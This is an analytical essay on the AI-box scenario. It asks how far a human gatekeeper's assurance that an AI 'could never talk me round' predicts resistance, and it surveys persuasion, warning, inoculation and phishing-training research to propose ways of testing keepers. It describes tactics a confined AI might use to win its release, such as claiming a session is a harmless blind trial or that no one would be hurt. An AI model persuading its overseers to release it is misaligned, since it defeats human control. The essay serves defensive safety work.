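The AI-box games count against the claim that nobody who has firmly decided against release can change their mind. Few people running an AI project would rely on a claim that sweeping. More likely they would have a particular candidate in front of them who says "it could never talk me round", and would have to decide how much to make of it. The argument for making very little of it has five premises:

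1. People who would yield give the assurance nearly as often as people who would hold out.
2. The assurance rests on introspection, which misses much of what influences people.
3. When researchers have measured people's confidence in their own resistance or judgement, it has been a poor guide to how they did.
4. The keeper is extrapolating from weaker persuaders than the one they would face.
5. Confidence can lower a person's guard, and it draws overconfident people to the post.

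If these claims are right, hearing the assurance should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the keeper would hold out. The claim about how often people give the assurance nearly amounts to that conclusion, because it puts the likelihood ratio close to one. The points about introspection, measured confidence and extrapolation support the conclusion, and someone could reject one of them and still accept it. The claim that confidence does harm goes further. If it held generally, the ratio could fall below one, and the assurance would then be evidence that the keeper would give in.

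### Who gives the assurance

People who go on to yield often give the assurance. Everyone Milgram asked expected to stop, though most of his volunteers did not, and both keepers in the 2002 games gave the assurance and then released the AI. But the strength of the evidence also depends on how often people who would hold out give the assurance, and nobody has measured that for keepers. The 2002 games don't provide a comparison, because Yudkowsky at first played only against people who gave the assurance.

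Some candidates would say "it could never talk me round" without believing it, because they want the job. Having to bet money on it would deter some of them. The commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* who offered to bet at ten to one was willing to stake up to $100,000, which would be a bad bet for anyone with serious doubts. But a bet wouldn't screen out people who sincerely believe they can't be persuaded and are wrong.

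An experiment could show that this premise is wrong. Researchers would ask a few hundred people whether a skilled persuader could persuade them, let the persuader try, and then compare the answers of those who held out with those of the people who didn't. If 80% of those who held out had said they couldn't be persuaded, but only 13% of the others had, the likelihood ratio would be about 6, enough to raise a 60% chance of holding out to 90%.

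### What looking inward can find

*Introspection*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sums up Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often explain their past judgements with plausible but inaccurate guesses. A keeper who gives an assurance has an even harder task, because they are describing a judgement they haven't made yet. They imagine the conversation and report that it wouldn't persuade them.

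In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky replies to people like McFadzean that someone who can't think of a convincing argument has only searched their own mind and not found one yet. The search is also lopsided, because keepers mostly think of arguments they can already answer. When a club chess player can't see how she would lose from a position, a grandmaster may still find a way.

The evidence that influence escapes notice is strong. Douglas and Sutton's readers underestimated how much their opinions had changed, and when a chatbot changed people's choice of book, many did not notice it steering them. It is less clear that a keeper's assurance rests only on introspection. An auditor who has spent twenty years refusing to sign off accounts for charming clients can point to a record, much of it on paper. The premise therefore applies mainly to keepers who can only imagine how they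 would respond. It would be doubtful if their predictions turned out to be as accurate as predictions based on their records.

### How well confidence has tracked performance

The likelihood ratios were all low, at about 1.2 for confidence about phishing emails, about 1.15 for Jones and colleagues' questionnaire, and at most 1.4 for promises to buy a daffodil. But none of them concerns people who predict that they will resist an AI and then have to do it, so their support for the argument is moderate and by analogy.

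Some evidence counts against this argument. In the further analysis by Albarracín and Mitchell that favoured confident students, confident and unconfident students differed by 1.66 points, a large gap on a seven-point scale, although the students had chosen their own reading.

Albarracín and Mitchell also cite John Bassili's finding that opinions resist attack better when people are more confident in them. That is confidence in the opinion, whereas a keeper's assurance expresses confidence in oneself. Jones and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since people who were surer of a particular correct answer were noticeably harder to talk out of it. An interviewer might therefore learn more by asking "How sure are you that releasing it would be dangerous, and why?" than by asking "Could it talk you round?" The premise would fail if confidence in oneself predicted resistance equally well.

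### Persuaders the keeper has never met

Anyone who has dealt only with human persuaders has almost certainly never met one as effective in a text conversation as a current AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated, from the spread of ability within each group of people they tested, that a newly recruited persuader, even an elite debater, would have less than one chance in a thousand of beating the AI systems. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so many keepers will have plenty of experience with AI. But getting a chatbot's help with a recipe doesn't prepare a keeper for one that argues for its own release.

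This is the best supported of the five premises, and the disagreement is mainly about how much it matters. A more skilful persuader is presumably harder to resist, but perhaps only slightly. Persuasion may have a ceiling, so that people who can resist a champion debater can resist any persuader. There is little sign of a ceiling so far. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, coached debaters were more persuasive than ordinary online workers, and AI systems were more persuasive still. To show a ceiling, researchers would have to test similar people against increasingly skilful persuaders and find that resistance stops falling.

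Knowing the subject may help a keeper resist persuasion a little. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the policy and 5.4 among those who knew more. A keeper would know far more about the case for confinement than these participants knew about British policy, but these figures are no reason to expect immunity.

### Whether confidence does harm

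Answers to further questions suggest why the confident students in Albarracín and Mitchell's research were less drawn to articles on their own side. Those who trusted their ability to defend their views expected to argue successfully against the opposing article and to remain sure of their opinion afterwards. A keeper who thinks the same way would see little reason to cut a conversation short.

Albarracín and Mitchell add two qualifications. Weak arguments may have no effect or even strengthen a person's existing view, so confident people who expose themselves to weak arguments come to no harm. People who are aware of the effect may also correct for it, so a keeper who has read this research may be less at risk than one who hasn't. The premise therefore holds only if the persuader has strong arguments and the keeper decides how much to hear.

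No one seems to have studied who volunteers to guard an AI, so the claim that the post attracts overconfident people rests on reasoning. It is plausible that people apply for jobs they think they can do, and a project that picks the most confident applicant makes matters worse. In Wang and colleagues' phishing study, advance confidence explained 2.5% of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.16. Suppose confidence and resistance were related equally weakly, and that both followed bell curves. Someone more confident than about 98 people in 100, which is two standard deviations above average, would on average be

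2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.32

standard deviations above average in resistance, ahead of only about 62 people in 100. The project would get a keeper slightly better than most who thinks they are one of the best.

This is the weakest premise, and the case for discounting the assurance doesn't need it. If an experiment raised the confidence of randomly chosen keepers and they held out as often as the rest, that would refute the claim that confidence lowers a keeper's guard. Comparing volunteers with staff a manager had assigned to the job would test the claim about who applies.

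### What the assurance is worth in numbers

A worked example shows how little a ratio near one can do. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose a project has 100 candidates, of whom 60 would hold out for as long as they had the job and 40 would yield at some point. Suppose also that 80% of those who would hold out give the assurance, as do 70% of those who would yield. The likelihood ratio is then

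0.80 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.14

The prior odds of holding out are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The assurance raises them to 1.5 × 1.14 ≈ 1.71, a probability of 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or about 63%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of the 60 who would hold out, 48 give the assurance, as do 28 of the 40 who would yield, so 48 of the 76 people who give it (63%) would hold out.

Suppose the project runs a trial in which someone tries to persuade each candidate to give in. If 90% of those who would hold out on the job pass the trial, and 30% of those who would yield also pass, the likelihood ratio is 3. A pass then raises the odds that a candidate would hold out from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 82%.

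| What the project learns | Would hold out (of 60) | Would yield (of 40) | Likelihood ratio | Chance the candidate would hold out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the assurance | 48 | 28 | 1.14 | 63% |
| Doesn't give it | 12 | 12 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Passes the trial | 54 | 12 | 3 | 82% |
| Fails the trial | 6 | 28 | 0.14 | 18% |

On these figures, refusing to give the assurance is stronger evidence than giving it. The estimate falls by ten points if a candidate refuses and rises by only three if they give it, because most candidates give the assurance. If a candidate gives the assurance and also passes the trial, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the estimate is about 84%, only two points higher than after passing the trial alone.

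Only extreme inputs would make the assurance strong evidence. If at least half of those who would yield give it, the ratio is at most 2, even if everyone who would hold out gives it too. The assurance could then raise a 60% chance of holding out to no more than 75%. The figure of 1.14 was chosen for convenience, but it is close to the ratios for phishing and for Jones and colleagues' questionnaire.

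The trial figures may overstate how well trials predict resistance. A candidate who holds out for an afternoon against a colleague has faced a weaker persuader than the one they would guard. If 70% of the people who would later yield could pass such a trial, passing it would be only about as good evidence of resistance as a promise to buy a daffodil is of buying one.

### One attempt or a hundred

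"I would hold out" can also mean different things depending on how often someone tries. Suppose a keeper has a 99% chance of holding out against any one attempt, which sounds very safe. If the attempts are independent, the chance of holding out against 100 of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A keeper who resists 99% of attempts is more likely than not to have given in by the seventieth. One who resists 95% has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 attempts, while one who resists 99.9% has about a 90% chance. Few people could tell from their own experience whether they fail one time in a hundred or one in a thousand, but over a long job that difference greatly changes their chance of giving in. If nobody could undo a release, a single failure would be permanent.

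The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If instead 99 keepers in 100 would never yield and one always would, a randomly chosen keeper would still have a 99% chance of resisting the first attempt, but also a 99% chance of resisting all 100. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since some people are more persuadable than others, but each person's resistance also varies from day to day.

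A series of attempts might be more dangerous than independent attempts would be if the system learned from each refusal what to try next, or less dangerous if each attempt made the keeper warier. Either way, a keeper who thinks of the assurance as a prediction about one conversation has overlooked most of the attempts they will have to resist.

### A settled policy of refusal

One answer is that a keeper doesn't have to be good at resisting arguments, because they only have to refuse. "No matter what it says, I can always just say no" could then be a rule that nothing the system says will count as a reason to release it. Someone who has given up drink doesn't weigh the merits of each glass. A keeper with such a rule wouldn't need to spot lies, rebut claims or check themselves for signs of influence. The volume of claims that seems to give AI systems their advantage wouldn't help the system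 either.

Yudkowsky's rules allow this, and the keeper may even say that they don't care how the AI was built. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he grants that the keeper can always keep saying "No". Some people seem to be this stubborn. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who studies how people decide what to believe, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, about experiments on whether people blindly follow those who chose before them. He said every group has enough "pigheaded" people to break the chain of copying.

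Refusal is probably the best method a lone keeper has, but adopting a rule is easier than keeping it. Russell and McFadzean were free to adopt such a rule, and both gave in. A rule also works only as long as the keeper thinks it applies. Instead of arguing for release, a persuader can argue that the people who wrote the rule never foresaw this emergency, or would want an exception if someone could reach them.

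If the rule against release has no exceptions, the project doesn't need a keeper, and it would be safer to build the system with no means of release. If the rule has exceptions, such as allowing release once the system has passed certain safety tests, the persuader only has to convince the keeper that the conditions have been met. A project could avoid this by having other people, who don't talk to the system, make that decision. That would be an improvement, but the safety would then come mostly from the arrangement, and the keeper's opinion of their own firmness would add little to it.

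### Mercier's case that people are hard to persuade

The argument may also rest on too gloomy a view of people. Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues at length against the idea that people are gullible. *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, highlights from his interview with 80,000 Hours, gives the evolutionary part of his case. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average, so if listeners were easy to exploit, they would have evolved to stop listening. Mercier thinks chimpanzees are closer to where humans started, since they generally ignore a human who points to where something is. Humans could become more open because they also became good at checking what others tell them.

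Listeners check, among other things, whether a speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. In Mercier's poker example, you don't believe even a brother or a good friend who advises you to fold, because his interests in that game are the opposite of yours. A keeper guarding an AI that argues for its own release is in much the same position and should be suspicious from the first line. Mercier thinks that most mistakes about trust come from trusting people too little.

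He also reinterprets some of the classic evidence for gullibility. Harkness (2020), a journalist who interviewed him, reports his point that the volunteers who took Milgram's set-up at face value were less likely to follow orders than those who expressed doubts about it. Obedience is less alarming if many of the obedient suspected that nobody was getting hurt. On AI specifically, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) studied 770 people who held structured conversations with one of four leading language models. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* concludes that the models could persuade only some kinds of people.

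Mercier is right that people are often hard to persuade, and anyone estimating how many keepers would yield should take that into account. But his argument affects the prior probability that a keeper will hold out, and does little to make the keeper's assurance stronger evidence. If 90% of candidates would hold out, then with the illustrative ratio of 1.14, a candidate's assurance raises the probability that they will hold out to about 91%. The project would have more reason to trust its keepers, but nearly all of that reason would come from facts about people in general.

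Several of Mercier's reasons also apply poorly to a keeper. When asked about AI, he told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't worried, but added that he didn't know much about language models. His main reason, like Simon's, is that attention is scarce. A persuasive case on a complicated moral question might need a whole book, which hardly anyone would read, but reading it would be a keeper's job.

The comparison with poker works only while the keeper sees the system as an opponent, which may be hard after months of accurate and useful answers. The point about Milgram's volunteers is also worrying here, because if people obey more readily when they doubt that anyone will get hurt, an obvious tactic for a system is to persuade its keeper that no one will.

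The reviewer in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people have exaggerated the gullibility of the average person, but finds it far less convincing that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. The first claim can be true without the second. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a stranger who posed as a doctor and said he had lost his wallet. Someone with excellent judgement can still make one such mistake in many years, and a single mistake could be enough for a keeper to fail.

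If Carrillo and colleagues' conclusion holds, the choice of keeper matters more, because the project would need to know who is susceptible. Jones and colleagues' questionnaire suggests that people's self-descriptions are a poor way to find out. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which AI systems were clearly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. This doesn't mean the AI systems persuaded everyone in those subgroups, but it suggests that the effect isn't confined to a few unusual people.

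### Critics who think other people are gullible

People who doubt keepers may be overestimating how gullible others are. Altay and Acerbi linked worry about misinformation to a low opinion of others, and Pronin notes in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* that people overestimate bias in human judgement in general.

That is a good reason to distrust a critic's estimate of how many keepers would yield. It doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, which compares how often keepers who would yield and keepers who would hold out say the same words, regardless of the size of each group. A critic who is certain that everyone would yield has no use for the argument, since nothing a candidate says could change that estimate. The argument matters most to people who think some keepers would hold out and want to know which ones.

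A critic who dismisses other people's assurances but thinks "I, at least, would hold out" is giving the same assurance on the same grounds, so it is equally weak evidence.

### When the keeper is right to change their mind

A keeper who changes their mind hasn't necessarily failed, because the system might be safe and its arguments might be good. Mercier describes experiments in which people are very sure of a wrong answer to a small logical or mathematical problem, yet change their minds quite easily once someone explains the right one. They are showing good judgement, and scoring them as "not resistant" would reward obstinacy. If keepers never gave way, the world might also lose the benefits of a safe system.

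Given this objection, a good keeper is better defined as someone who refuses when release would be a mistake and can recognise when it would not. By that standard, the assurance looks like weaker evidence, because someone who keeps a promise to refuse "no matter what it says" has shown only stubbornness, which is useful when release would be a mistake and harmful when it would not.

The logic problems also differ from a keeper's problem because people can check a puzzle's solution once they see it, whereas a keeper can't check from inside the conversation whether a system is safe. People in conversation are poor at telling good claims from bad ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims a group of persuaders made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did, accounting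 for 89% of the variation compared with 75%. Feeling convinced by an argument is therefore weak evidence that it is sound, for much the same reason that people's confidence in their own resistance is weak evidence that they can resist.

A keeper should still take a good argument seriously, but it will be just as good the next day, when people who weren't in the conversation examine it. Waiting usually does less harm than a mistaken release, though it might not if the system really could prevent a disaster that was under way.

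### Weak evidence and weak keepers

Candidates may be insulted by the argument if they wrongly take it to mean that giving the assurance shows they would give in. In the illustrative example the ratio was above one, so the assurance still counted slightly in the candidate's favour. The argument also doesn't lower anyone's starting probability. If colleagues have watched a candidate for ten years and think they are 95% likely to hold out, the candidate remains about 95% likely after giving the assurance, and the trust is justified by those ten years.

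Critics sometimes go further and treat the assurance as a warning sign. That would be right only if people who would yield gave it more often than people who would hold out, and the only support for this is the claim that confidence does harm, the weakest of the five premises. Even if the illustrative figures were reversed, so that 70% of those who would hold out and 80% of those who would yield gave the assurance, hearing it would lower a 60% chance that a candidate would hold out only to about 57%. Rejecting candidates for sounding sure of themselves would be the same mistake as hiring them for it, because nearly everyone gives the assurance, whether or not they would hold out.

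## Correcting overconfidence and testing resistance

A project that learns little from a keeper's assurance can instead try to make its keepers harder to persuade, or test how hard they are to persuade already. Training can backfire because defensive confidence can make people less careful about what they expose themselves to. A keeper who leaves a course much more confident but only slightly more resistant could be worse off than before. A remedy's effect on people's confidence therefore matters as well as its effect on their resistance.

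### Being told and being shown

Sagarin and colleagues tried to correct the illusion of invulnerability. In a pilot survey, students rated how much television advertising affected them and their peers, with higher numbers meaning less affected. They gave themselves 3.6 and their peers 2.9.

The next experiments used adverts with bogus authorities, such as an actor in a white coat who recommends a medicine. Students learned to trust an authority in an advert only if the person was an expert on the product. Afterwards they found adverts with bogus authorities less persuasive and adverts with genuine ones more persuasive. In a second experiment, the training also worked on adverts the students had not seen before, and its effects lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

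The third experiment, with 320 students, tested whether it helps people to learn that they themselves are vulnerable. One version of the lesson told students that they were. In another, students first wrote down how convincing they found an advert featuring a fake stockbroker. The lesson then referred them to their answers and pointed out that anyone who had found the advert even somewhat convincing had been fooled. When students went on to rate other adverts, those who had only been told they were vulnerable were not significantly more resistant to bogus authorities than a control group, but those who had seen themselves fooled were.

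The likely reason is that "you are vulnerable" sounds like a statement about people in general, and people tend to apply such statements to everyone else. The Stanford students who read that most people overrate themselves mostly stood by their own ratings, and Epley and Dunning's students would not use the typical person's behaviour to predict their own. Students find it harder to dismiss an answer in their own handwriting, because it shows the advert's influence without their having to look inward for it. The Stanford students had also just shown a bias, but they had no proof of which of them were wrong.

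This is good evidence for a modest claim. Rating an advert is very different from buying the product, and students can easily use their ratings to show that they have understood the lesson. The demonstration relied on a single bogus example, and students may be more likely than other people to treat an experiment as a test to pass. Telling may also work a little, since a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't prove that the two groups differ.

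The method does at least address overconfidence directly, since it works by lowering people's opinion of their own resistance. A project could adapt it by having an AI argue candidates out of a correct answer and then showing them what they had written beforehand. The written record would also avoid the memory error Douglas and Sutton found, in which people recall their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. Some candidates might decide that seeing the trick once had made them immune to it, and nobody seems to have checked for this.

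### Warning people beforehand

The easiest remedy is forewarning, or telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled experiments in which people expected a message that disagreed with them. Some experimenters measured opinions after the message, and others between the warning and the message.

People who have been warned about a message resist it more once it arrives. In an earlier analysis of 12 studies, the average benefit was r = .18, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. But before the message arrives, people who expect it often move towards its position, by 0.37 standard deviations across 20 studies (uncertainty range 0.28 to 0.46).

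Wood and Quinn think people shift toward a message before hearing it to avoid feeling gullible. Someone who expects to lose an argument can agree a little in advance, so that the argument seems to have changed nothing. Several results fit this explanation. Warnings that named the topic but not the speaker's position had no clear effect, presumably because there was nothing to agree with. When experimenters cancelled the message, people's opinions returned to where they had been. The shift was also larger when the warning mentioned an intent to persuade (0.42 against 0.22), although one might expect that to make people resist.

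Nine of the individual studies described the coming message as highly persuasive, and in all nine people moved towards it, by 0.24 to 1.33 standard deviations. In the ten that left its strength uncertain, the shift towards it ranged from −0.27 to 0.86. Most of the nine also presented the speaker as an expert, so it's hard to tell which feature mattered.

Telling keepers that they will face a superhuman persuader might therefore soften some keepers' positions before the system writes anything. This is less likely for keepers than for students, because people tend to respond to a warning by rehearsing their own arguments when the topic matters to them. But a keeper whose position did soften would probably think they had become more open-minded.

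Forewarning doesn't seem to make people overconfident. In a 1986 experiment that Wood and Quinn describe, people who knew that a message was meant to persuade them worried more about being manipulated than people who didn't know, at least until the message arrived.

#### Warnings about chatbots

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* recently tested a similar warning about AI. In the study, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running GPT-5.6 Terra, instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that aim. A third of the participants saw no notice, a third saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI, and the rest saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

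Opinions moved 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points when people had read the instructions. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. People who had read the instructions argued back more and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

Halving the effect is impressive for a single card of text, though the researchers caution that the reduction might fade as people get used to such notices. They also chose policies on which people had been persuadable, and the experiment can't show which part of the card caused the reduction.

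The remaining 6.3 points matter more to a keeper than the half that disappeared, because keepers already know the system's goal, as the people who read the card did. Those readers knew which side the chatbot would argue, how it would argue and that it would conceal this, yet they still moved half as far as people who knew none of it. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative, but the published results don't show how far they thought it had moved them. Someone who has read the chatbot's instructions could easily feel that they have seen through it.

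Warnings can also make people resist good arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their opinion from 34.4% to 22.1%.

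The warned participants wrote more and argued more, which made them harder to correct, though in another setting it would look like vigilance. A keeper also has to recognise when release would be right, so a warning that raises resistance to everything is not enough. Sagarin and colleagues' lesson did better in this respect, at least for adverts, because it made genuine authorities more persuasive.

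### Practising resistance

Inoculation goes further than a warning by having people practise answering opposing arguments. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. People first see weak versions of the arguments against their view, along with material supporting their view, and work out replies. They then have these ready when they face the full-strength arguments.

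Albarracín and Karan report that a meta-analysis of 54 studies confirmed that inoculation, or practice against weakened arguments, helps people resist persuasion. Practice also helped people resist arguments they had not rehearsed, and it made little difference whether the persuasion attempt came after a day or a week. Among the other remedies, only forewarning has a comparable body of evidence. But whoever prepares the weakened arguments has to know what the stronger ones will be like. Nobody can know this for an AI more capable than any existing one, so a person guarding such an AI would have to rely on practice against weaker arguments carrying over.

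Inoculation can make people more confident. *Good news about bad news* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reports that a game that teaches the techniques of fake news made players better at spotting those techniques and more confident in their judgements. Confidence rose only in players whose judgements had improved, as it should. Their confidence was about particular headlines, and Banerjee and colleagues found this kind of confidence to be a fairly good sign of accuracy. Similar training narrowed the third-person gap in Chen and Chiu's experiment.

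These results are encouraging, but the players practised on the same sort of material that the researchers used to test them. A keeper who has resisted several weak arguments might conclude that they can resist strong ones. An honest inoculation course would therefore tell keepers how weak the practice arguments were and include some that were likely to persuade them.

#### Playing the part of the AI

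In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model being trained. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose which of two replies would earn the higher reward. The tutorial also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

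Afterwards, the 274 participants talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The odds of giving in were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video. If half the people who watched the video gave in, about 37% of those who took the tutorial would. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true reduction in the odds could be from about 1% to 66%.

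The tutorial also raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70, but those ratings didn't predict who gave in. The training seems to have changed resistance and self-image separately, so asking trainees how much they had learned would reveal almost nothing about how they would behave. Fan and colleagues can't say what produced the resistance, which applied to the charity as well as the scam.

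### Phishing training at work

Many employers use a method like Sagarin and colleagues'. They send staff harmless imitation phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining that they were fooled and how to spot the next phishing email. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly rounds. They randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

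Trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. On the most successful email, a fake notice about vacation policy, 31% of the control group clicked, compared with 30% to 32% of each trained group. All staff also had to take a separate course every year, and people who had just completed it clicked about as often as people who had last taken it a year ago.

This is weak evidence against the idea that people learn from seeing themselves fooled, because most of these people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the training visits ended within ten seconds, and staff finished only 24% of the lessons. The 1.7 points is also an average that includes everyone who hadn't clicked and therefore received no lesson, so the benefit to those who did see one was probably larger. Sagarin and colleagues' students had to read the lesson, and no doubt gave it more attention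 than someone with a full inbox would.

Staff who completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who began one and gave up. With plain pages of advice, each extra lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Neither comparison was randomized, because staff decided whether to finish, and only people who kept clicking could finish several lessons. Ho and colleagues think the difference between the two formats is some evidence that the interactive lessons taught people something.

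The trial did not measure confidence. Ho and colleagues mention earlier research in which phishing exercises lowered people's belief in their own ability, so the exercises may correct overconfidence in those who click, even when they do little to improve resistance. Staff who don't click get no feedback and can conclude that they are good at spotting phishing, but hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the eighth.

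### How hard a trial has to be

Passing a test of resistance can be far better evidence than a person's assurance that they would resist, but that depends on how good the persuader is. In UC San Diego Health's phishing tests, the weakest email fooled 1.8% of recipients and the strongest fooled 30.8%.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the staff are careful and half are careless, and that a careless person is three times as likely to click on any given email. The table gives the likelihood ratio in favor of someone being careful if they don't click.

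| Subject of the email | Share who clicked | Likelihood ratio of not clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% | 1.02 |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 7.6% | 1.09 |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% | 1.26 |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% | 1.57 |

Ignoring the weakest phishing email is almost no evidence of resistance, because nearly everyone ignores it. Clicking on any of the emails triples the estimated odds that someone is careless, so failing an easy trial is much more informative than passing one. It is also hard to know in advance which trials are easy. The emails about open enrolment and vacation policy were both dull notices about staff benefits, but one fooled four times as many people as the other.

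A keeper's trial should therefore use the strongest persuader available and try many approaches. At present that means an AI system writing at full length and speed, since the systems Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat elite debaters under those conditions. A friendly colleague playing the AI for an afternoon would be too easy a test, like the Outlook password email.

Even the best available persuader is presumably weaker than the system people worry about. The project could reduce this problem, though not remove it, by running the same trial with increasingly able persuaders to see whether the share of candidates who hold out levels off. If it keeps falling, passing against the strongest persuader tested is little evidence that a candidate would resist a stronger one.

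The number of trials also matters. Someone who gives way to 31% of attempts still has about one chance in twenty of getting through eight in a row, so eight passes can't rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at that level would take about 300 attempts without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Few candidates would sit through that many, and those who did would become very familiar with the test.

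### Stakes and secrecy

People may behave differently when nothing real depends on the result. Fan and colleagues told participants that they wouldn't lose any money and asked them to act as though the payments were real. People can be generous with imaginary money, which would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it is. Imaginary stakes could also hide a weakness. People in a mock release don't dread making a terrible mistake, but they also feel little pity for the prisoner and don't believe that lives depend on letting it out.

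Using an AI in place of the person guarding the money is cheaper but seems to be a worse test. OpenAI tested whether one model could talk another into handing over money and reported success rates of up to 57% with GPT-4o. When Fan and colleagues gave people a version of the same task, 32.4% of those without the tutorial paid. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap gives reason to doubt that a model can stand in for a person.

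The stakes of a trial feel most real when the keeper doesn't know it is under way. Staff at UC San Diego Health knew that their employer sent fake phishing emails among the real ones, but not when. A project could do the same by disconnecting the release control for certain shifts without telling the keeper which. In the AI-box games, by contrast, both players knew throughout that it was a game.

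If keepers know that some conversations are blind trials, a system can argue that this is one of them, that the control isn't connected and that letting it out would therefore do no harm. The argument might well work, because in Milgram's experiments the volunteers who doubted the shocks were real obeyed more readily than those who believed in them. The project would have to treat any release as a failure, whatever the keeper believed about the control. A keeper who thought, even for a minute, that they had released a dangerous system would also be distressed, so keepers would need to agree to such trials before taking the job.

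Some further choices would make the results more useful:

- **Record what the keeper does.** Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI versions best at changing opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures, so a questionnaire about the keeper's attitudes is no substitute for seeing whether they press the button.
- **Include cases where release is right.** Otherwise a candidate who refuses everything gets full marks, and the trial can't distinguish judgement from obstinacy.
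- **Take the assurance first and seal it.** If nobody running the trial knows what the candidates predicted, comparing the predictions with the results would supply the likelihood ratio that nobody has measured.

### Records and the opinions of colleagues

A record of past conduct avoids the artificiality of a trial, since the stakes were real and the person did not know the conduct would later be assessed. But a clean record may be largely luck. At UC San Diego Health, 44% of staff never clicked in eight months. Judging by each email's success rate, roughly 35% would never have clicked even if every employee had been equally easy to fool. So employees did differ, but chance and weak emails could account for most of the clean records.

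Records of resistance are more informative when they include the attempts as well as the outcomes. "She has never leaked a document" is weak evidence if nobody has asked her for one, and stronger if the file holds requests from three journalists and a rival firm, with her reply to each. The auditor with twenty years of written refusals has this kind of record, though it covers only human persuaders.

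The remaining source of evidence is people who know the candidate. No study appears to have asked colleagues to predict how well someone would resist persuasion and then checked their predictions. Colleagues may predict this better than the candidate, since students in Epley and Dunning's research predicted their peers' generosity more accurately than their own. Colleagues also judge by what they have seen someone do, without the misleading evidence of introspection.

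Colleagues may also be biased, since the third-person effect suggests that they will overrate how easily other people give way. Walker et al. found that people see those they like as no more biased than themselves, so a friend may rate the candidate as generously as the candidate would. A project could get round the first problem by asking colleagues to rank several candidates, because a rater who thinks everyone is gullible can still put them in the right order. For the second, it could ask people who have worked with the candidate but don't particularly like them.

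Asking about events instead of character would also help. "Is she easily led?" is likely to get a guess, as is "Could it talk you round?" If a colleague can describe the last time the woman changed her mind under pressure, including who was pressing her and how long it took, other people may have seen it and be able to confirm the account.
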